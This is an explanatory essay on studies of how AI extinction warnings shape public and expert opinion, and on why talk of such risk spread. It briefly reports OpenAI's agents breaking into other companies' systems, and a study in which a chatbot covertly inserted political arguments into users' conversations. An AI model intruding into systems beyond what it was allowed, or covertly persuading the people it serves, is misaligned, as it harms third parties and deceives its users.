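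Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style.

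Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first study they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how big its impact would be. The third study used all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating:

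| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
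| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi raised their P values to account for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance.

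The warnings made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make present harms seem less serious, and in the first study they made AI seem more capable of causing those too. These results fit the idea that one frightening claim about a technology makes people warier of it in general.

The best evidence for distraction comes from the second study, in which the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study found a small rise. Judging by its P value, its margin of error was about 0.3 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That range rules out a large distraction effect among these readers, but not a small one.

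In a press release titled *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich described people as much more worried about present problems than about future catastrophe. That goes slightly beyond what participants were asked. They thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than present harms, and less likely to do so, but they rated the impact of both kinds of risk about equally. That is strange if a catastrophe could mean the end of humanity, and it suggests that people used the scale loosely.

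### Attention in institutions

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", had once believed the distraction argument. When the Zurich paper came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also pointed out that the paper had studied individual opinions, not the coalitions that influence policy, but he thought events had not supported the worry about coalitions either.

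The experiments can't settle that second question. A person can rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, but a parliament has limited sitting days and a newspaper has limited front-page space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, likewise concludes that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

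The evidence on institutions is mixed and much weaker, since researchers cannot randomly assign governments to receive warnings. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At Bletchley Park a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk were about subjects connected to existential danger. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

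Funding does not seem to have fallen either. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. But foundations plan grants months ahead, and Ford might have given even more without the talk of extinction.

Some members of the public do see AI extinction risk as competing with other concerns. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities were more important, and they mentioned climate change particularly often. These people were mostly defending causes outside AI, whereas the critics feared that warnings of extinction would draw attention away from AI's present harms.

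### Whether warnings persuade readers

In several smaller studies, people answered questions about AI before and after receiving a warning about it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes one in which 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video. On average, they put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards. The observatory campaigns to raise awareness of such risks.

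Something similar happened at the Harvard talk in March 2026, where Nate Soares presented the argument of his book. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-authored, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

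Neither study had a control group. People who answer the same question twice, with a warning in between, can easily guess which way the researchers expect them to move. Some may also just pick a different number the second time.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports informal polls in which about 570 Americans each read one of eleven short arguments. Ten argued for existential risk, for example that people will build highly competent machines whose goals conflict with human welfare. The eleventh, a dummy, had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers rated the dummy the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates of the risk.

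In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate of the probability of human extinction or disempowerment after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3%. If 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 17, so the evidence that short arguments raise people's estimates at all is weak.

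Counterarguments had a bigger effect. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. Many of those who lowered their estimates still said they found the argument fairly compelling. With 40 people this is rough evidence, but it suggests that much of a warning's effect may depend on readers not seeing a reply, though outside experiments they often do.

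AI experts seem harder to persuade than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a survey of 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students who were each given one of four texts to read. These included an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and, as a control, a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers' concern rose slightly at most, whichever text they read. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only large differences.

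Severin Field's explanation is that experts have already settled on seeing AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. He also found that those who knew less about the safety literature were less worried, and suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. But it could equally be that worried people read more of the literature. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, a good introduction by Russell should also have made more of a difference.

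### Arguments, tone and messengers

The arguments that did best in AI Impacts' polls were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as events moving too fast or people building catastrophic tools. Arguments about machines as a rival species did less well, and the argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use very often, did worst.

One reader of the results suggested that the expert argument may have given some participants a reason to worry less. It mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example, but the median participant had already said 11% before reading anything.

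The differences between arguments may also be mostly noise. Noah Wilson, who supports building a mass movement for AI safety, randomly gave 100 people one of four readings and found no statistically significant difference between the readings. He reports that 79% said the reading had made them more concerned, but he had no control group, and a fifth of his participants were friends and relatives.

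Tone has a clearer effect. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, for which she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two or no article. All three articles said that future AI might cause a catastrophe, but the hopeful one focused on efforts to prevent it. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. About 9% of its readers gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of those who read no article.

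All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, by amounts that did not differ significantly. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most, though readers found it less credible, which partly offset its effect. The hopeful article made people think regulation would work, and that belief seems to have mattered even more for their support than fear did. Since there was only one article of each kind, some other difference between them could explain part of the results.

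What a text is about seems to matter more than its wording. Critics often complain that describing AI as something that thinks and decides misleads the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans explanatory articles either with or without such language, and found little or no difference in how readers' opinions changed.

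A further 97 people read unedited extracts about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive about whether their views on losing control of AI had changed. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so the objection to studies without a control group applies here too.

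The source of a warning may matter as well. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more articles and videos on 350 Americans. Its *AI X-risk in the News* concludes that items from trusted outlets tended to work better. An article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, while one from Fox News raised it by about four. But a different Time article also raised it by only about four, and a Fox News video raised it by about eight, so trust in the outlet can't be the whole explanation.

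### Messages meant to mobilise

Campaigners care more about whether people will act than about how they rate risk. The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand regulation of AI, tested messages in October 2025 and concluded that warning of extinction is a poor way to recruit people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

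Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose between messages, which gives a clearer ranking than asking them to rate each one separately. But a theme can come last even if its message works. The test also recorded what people found compelling, not whether they later signed a petition or contacted a politician. In the foundation's own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

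The foundation attributes the poor result for extinction to psychology, saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about things unlike anything they have experienced. Avoidance of death fits the results badly, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and did noticeably better. The lack of comparable experience fits well, and suggests that the result could change once people have seen an AI system do something alarming.

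Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

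For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into other companies' systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Both liberals and conservatives now found future catastrophe more plausible. Many compared the story to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

This was not a randomised experiment. The second script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and the firm's summary gives no numbers. However, its finding about the executives agrees with AI Impacts' result for expert opinion. Plausibly, a warning from an authority works mainly on people who trust that authority, while an incident can persuade people who have less trust in the messenger.

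Engagious also tested an optimistic script. There is little other evidence on how people react to AI's existential promise. Participants did not believe many of the script's claims about health, long life, food and the economy. But Engagious was looking for the best argument for safety rules, so it had little reason to make the optimistic script as persuasive as possible.

Message tests can also measure the effect of a false claim. In March 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research tested how far a political advert moved voters towards Democratic candidates. The advert said that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours technological innovation, objects that the figure has no credible basis. If so, the test shows at most what voters would do if they believed the claim.

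### How long the effects last

Most of these studies questioned people within minutes of giving them a message, and none reports a follow-up with the same people weeks or months later. The Existential Risk Observatory pointed to earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but newer evidence from other topics suggests they are less durable.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed an issue with a chatbot or a skilled human persuader. In two of these, the chatbot moved opinion by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation, but 1.9 points remained five to ten months later. Over the same period, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. If warnings about extinction fade at the same rate as the chatbot's arguments, the observatory's rise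 of 6.8 points would shrink to about one point within a year.

People outside experiments hear such warnings repeatedly, which could sustain the effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested repetition on a different subject. For eight weeks, a chatbot slipped arguments about a universal basic income into its conversations with people who were using it for other things. The estimated effect would have changed the vote on a basic income by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. In an ordinary survey experiment, a single open conversation on the same subject had moved people by about a third of a standard deviation, a large effect for this kind of research. The hidden arguments were probably weaker than the open ones, but people also read messages less attentively in daily life than when they are paid to read them.

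## Explanations of the shift

Anonymous surveys suggest that the typical AI researcher was no more worried in 2023 than in 2016, but what scientists, executives and politicians said in public had changed enormously. The five common explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly true, but they lead to different predictions about who changed and when.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
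| AI became visibly more capable | Worry rises after impressive new systems, first among the people who understand them best, and doesn't fall while systems improve |
| Credible insiders spoke | Worry and official interest rise soon after well-known people issue warnings |
| Funded organisations promoted the issue | Attention grows with spending and is greatest where the money went |
| Companies gained from the claim | Companies warn when it attracts investment or heads off a law, and go quiet when warnings cost them something |
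| Repetition made the claim plausible | Worry jumps after striking events, rests on little knowledge and fades easily |

### More capable systems

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, years before many experts had expected a machine to play Go so well. The win did little to make claims that AI could cause human extinction more credible. The White House set the danger aside in October 2016, and researchers were mocking Elon Musk for warning about it in the summer of 2017.

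In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but unusually, it withheld the full version. The company was worried about spam, impersonation and fake news, not extinction. Newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-3 impressed programmers in 2020, but they had to join a waiting list to use it.

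ChatGPT was a bigger jump in visibility than in ability. It ran on a refined version of GPT-3, and developers had been using similar models for months, but its release in November 2022 let anyone try one for free. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was clearly better. From 2025 companies sold agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer instead of just answering questions.

Advances in AI systems explain the shift better among experts than among the public. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio cited the new systems when they changed their minds, and the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts brought their forecasts forward sharply after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Among the public, however, many who fear that AI will end humanity don't expect it to outperform professionals within ten years.

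### Insiders

Hinton is the clearest case of a credible insider. He told the New York Times he had left Google so that he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company (Fortune, 2023). Politicians responded to such warnings, and the evidence of this influence is unusually direct. Within five months of the one-sentence statement on extinction, Ursula von der Leyen had read it to the European Parliament and Rishi Sunak had quoted it in a speech.

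Seniority doesn't explain which warnings spread. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), finds it odd that a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, set off the panic of September 2026 by repeating claims that were years old. He thinks interviewers assumed that the people who build AI must know best. The presenter of the BBC's Newsnight replied only "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton said that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable".

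In 2023, Meredith Whittaker complained that people choose which experts to listen to partly by who the experts are. She said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that women, particularly Black women, had raised more concrete concerns earlier and at greater risk to their careers. Google had dismissed one of them, Timnit Gebru, in 2020, and Whittaker said Hinton had not supported his colleagues at the time. This explanation still has to account for why the public listened to some insiders and ignored others.

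### Money

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, both relied on wealthy donors. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a much larger sum in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. According to its *Finances*, the institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach.

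Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the foundation's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million, an average of $42 million a year and 12% of everything it gave away. The figure comes from an analysis on LessWrong, not from the foundation's accounts.

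The recipients included researchers, campaigners and journalists:

- The Center for AI Safety received $1.87 million in October 2023, following an earlier grant that April, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety*. The foundation called it an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of costs.
- OpenAI received $30 million in 2017, when it was still a non-profit.
- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism received money to place reporters in newsrooms.
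- More than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks had their salaries paid by the foundation, as Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported for Politico.

The fellows caused the most controversy. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy was the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical skills in government for a year or two. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon replies in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that it doesn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views. Stretton's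 description is imprecise, because the funder was a foundation, not an AI company. But the foundation had also financed OpenAI and had firm views on which dangers mattered.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* goes further, crediting three rich men with the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. They are Moskovitz, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran a cryptocurrency exchange. The dates don't support a simple version of this claim. The movement lost one of its biggest donors when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, but attention to its cause then grew faster than ever.

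Money more plausibly explains why the movement was ready when ChatGPT created an audience. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety already had staff, contacts and a message. They could get a letter in front of hundreds of prominent people within weeks, which scattered academics could hardly have done. The movement's opponents also had money. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund to support candidates who favoured light regulation. It had more than $100 million, over twice what the Future of Life Institute spent that year.

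### The case that companies benefit

Many critics, including Meredith Whittaker, think the warnings spread because they suited AI companies. She told Fast Company that talk of rogue machines distracts people from the fact that "these are technologies controlled by a handful of corporations", which decide what AI does and whom it serves. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) likewise argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Whittaker was still disputing apocalyptic predictions in October 2026, according to El Mostrador's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026).

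She also said there was no evidence that AI models had a "spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. This is the weaker part of her case, because the argument about loss of control doesn't require consciousness, and whether people could unplug a capable system in time is disputed.

Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. AI executives, by contrast, volunteer that their products might destroy civilisation, which even the nuclear industry never did. Kayser-Bril thinks they do this because a frightening future makes present problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small, and makes the companies look like the only ones able to manage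 the danger. El Louadi expects such warnings to protect the largest firms from competition and privacy law.

Critics in 2026 put more weight on investment. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented sums. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and warning that AI could kill everyone makes it sound that powerful.

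Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not", and he does not accuse anybody of lying. This is the best form of the argument because it holds even if executives believe what they say. Warnings can work this way without a secret plan, as long as a company notices that its founders' fears don't put off investors and has no reason to keep them quiet.

Some companies' behaviour in 2023 fits the argument well. Musk signed the pause letter the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman toured world capitals asking for regulation, but OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken the AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed this using European Commission documents. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that the law should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as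 "high risk", a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left that label out, and a campaigner at European Digital Rights who read the paper said OpenAI had got what it asked for.

### Replies, and what a motive proves

The documents are also hard to reconcile with Kayser-Bril's view that companies used existential risk to fend off the AI Act. In 2022, while legislators were settling how to treat general-purpose models, OpenAI told them that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself. It succeeded with the ordinary argument that its product was fairly safe. After talk of catastrophe became respectable, legislators gave the makers of the most capable models more duties.

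California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, is a better test because it specifically addressed catastrophic harm from very expensive models. If companies had raised the alarm to get rules that suited them, they should have welcomed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill. The companies' opposition counts against the idea that they wanted strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, but much less against the idea that they wanted to sound responsible without accepting binding rules.

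The companies were also divided. In 2023, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI warned of extreme risks and kept their best models closed, while Meta's AI leaders called such fears "ridiculous", according to OODA Loop. Meta was releasing its models for anyone to download, which strict safety rules might have stopped. Each company's view of the danger therefore matched its business interests, as the critics would expect. But dismissing the danger can also be self-interested, and if warnings reliably increased sales, Meta would have had a commercial reason to issue them too.

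Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI raises another doubt, because he found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The commercials show AI organising a book club or helping a child to write a fan letter. Companies apparently don't think fear sells to customers. The warnings could still be aimed at investors, but Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, concedes that AI shares fell during the panic of September 2026. Shares fall for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

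Many people who issue warnings have no obvious stake in an AI company, and some gave one up. Bengio is a university professor, Hinton left Google, and Coxon resigned before any of his Anthropic shares vested. But Whittaker suggested that Hinton still had money in many AI start-ups. Tallinn has been on the Future of Life Institute's board since it began, and Salon (2024) reports that he put $25 million into Anthropic and led its first big funding round, which raised $124 million. The institute refuses donations from AI companies, but one of its five directors helped start an AI company.

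The claim is also older than the companies. El Louadi himself traces it to I. J. Good in 1965, and Nick Bostrom's book came out a year before OpenAI was founded. The critics can reply that an industry may amplify an idea it didn't invent. But in some cases the idea influenced the industry. Musk, for example, helped found OpenAI partly because he was afraid of AI.

If the critics are right about the motive, that is a reason to discount what executives say, but not a reason to think the danger is unreal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and then hears a company warn about it. If the company had an 80% chance of giving the warning whether or not the danger was real, the listener should stay at 10%. If the chance was 80% when the danger was real and 40% when it wasn't, the listener should move to about 18%. A profit motive narrows the gap between those two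 chances, which makes the warning weaker evidence. The warning should lower the estimate below 10% only if companies were more likely to give warnings when there was no danger than when there was. The arguments about goals and control don't depend on anyone's word, so the motive doesn't weaken them.

### Repetition

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed a general theory of how alarm spreads. It starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In an *availability cascade*, somebody expresses a belief, others repeat it, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible, which leads to more repetition.

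Two processes usually drive the cascade. The first is about information. A man says that an old waste dump is dangerous, and a neighbour who knows nothing about it believes him. A third person would have laughed at the idea but starts to take it seriously because two people believe it. By the time a fifth person joins in, it seems impossible that so many could be wrong, although nobody has examined the dump. Kuran and Sunstein don't consider this irrational, since most people can't check such things for themselves. The second is about reputation. People say whatever seems likely to win approval, whether or not they believe it.

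Some activists, companies and officials understand how cascades work and try to start them. Kuran and Sunstein call these people *availability entrepreneurs*, and the term, which isn't an insult, fits the organisers of the open letters. Kuran and Sunstein write that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights.

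Marc Andreessen calls the theory of availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. *Availability Cascades* opens with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with "hobgoblins, most of them imaginary". The theory doesn't imply that most alarms are imaginary, and it applies equally to enthusiasm. Investors who buy AI shares because everyone else seems confident are also part of a cascade.

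The theory explains several odd features of public opinion about AI. Kuran and Sunstein expect beliefs of this kind to be fragile, because they rest on little information, and to spread through some groups while missing others. Many Americans who call extinction likely don't treat AI as an important political issue, and by September 2026 liberals were much more worried than conservatives. The theory also helps explain the reach of Coxon's post. Lichtenberg suggests that an early post may become visible enough to reach a huge audience for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share it first, while an almost identical post does not.

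In Kuran and Sunstein's account of how reputation spreads a fear, people mostly exaggerate the fear to fit in. Before 2023, however, some AI researchers appear to have hidden theirs because colleagues would laugh at it. Once enough famous people had signed the extinction statement, admitting to the fear became much safer. The closest parallel among Kuran and Sunstein's own examples is the sudden fall of communism, a cascade that revealed beliefs people already had, as those who had kept quiet discovered how many others agreed with them.

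Kuran and Sunstein's cascade theory does not explain Hinton and Bengio well. It predicts that people with a lot of knowledge of their own will resist a cascade, but Hinton and Bengio changed their views early, against the views of many colleagues.

### What the dates rule out

Monmouth's second poll found that worry about AI had risen by January 2023. That was before the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the companies' joint warning, so none of them could have caused the rise. ChatGPT could have, and so could years of repeated warnings from people like Musk and Stephen Hawking.

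Worry then fell until the end of 2024, although AI kept improving. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and was much better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors. If capability alone drove public worry, worry should have risen. Defenders of the capability explanation can reasonably reply that the public reacts to what it notices, and that most people don't ask a chatbot for difficult mathematics, but this explains worry by public attention rather than by capability.

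The fall in public worry is also hard to explain by money or corporate interest. Open Philanthropy was still making grants, and OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, close to the low point of worry, so it evidently didn't need a frightened public to attract investors. Repetition explains the fall better, since a belief that depends on hearing about something should weaken when people hear about it less.

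Public worry about AI rose again in the first half of 2025, while officials such as J. D. Vance and executives such as Altman were talking mainly about opportunity. If the public took its fears from company executives, worry should have fallen. AI agents were spreading in those months, but few people used them, and few read "AI 2027", which came out in April. The clearest change was that Americans were becoming more negative about AI's effect on society.

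Governments followed a different timetable. Britain accepted the long-term risk in its AI strategy of September 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before the insiders and companies spoke up together. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had been studying the subject for years, which may have influenced the government. In 2025 the American government changed its language even though AI was still improving, donors were still giving and scientists were still issuing warnings. A new president and the race with China account for that change, which none of the five explanations covers.

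### Data centres and jobs

Lichtenberg offers another explanation for the reaction to Coxon, that people were already angry about AI for more ordinary reasons. Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, having been split about evenly between support, opposition and indecision. By September, 64% told Reuters and Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. At least 71% opposed having one nearby, which made data centres less popular than nuclear power stations. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

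When Hinton resigned in 2023, there was no such anger to draw on. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic as opinion was turning, and Coxon left afterward. This sequence fits the explanation, but three cases are weak evidence because many other sequences would also have fit. OpenAI's agents had also broken into other companies' systems in July, and Coxon's senior colleagues publicly backed him.

Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown in response to a panic that began when an employee accused two of their companies of gambling with people's lives. Lennard finds it suspicious that they did so just as Americans were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms, but the executives didn't choose the moment.

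If anger about data centres feeds fear of extinction, the two should rise together. YouGov's polls show no detectable change in concern about extinction between June 2025, before opinion turned against data centres, and spring 2026, just after it did, although the second poll may have come too soon to show one. In a stronger test, conservatives were no more worried about extinction in September 2026 than in 2023, even though the backlash against data centres had crossed party lines.

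Polls don't show fear for the human race and general unease about AI reliably moving together. Fear for the human race rose between 2015 and 2023 and declined in 2024 without a matching change in general unease. Both got worse together only in 2025, and fear for jobs doesn't seem to have been the reason.

The backlash therefore explains how far Coxon's warning spread better than it explains what people believed about it. Someone furious about an electricity bill has a reason to share a post attacking AI companies, and a senator who hears from thousands of such people has a reason to respond, even if none of them has become more convinced that AI will kill everyone.
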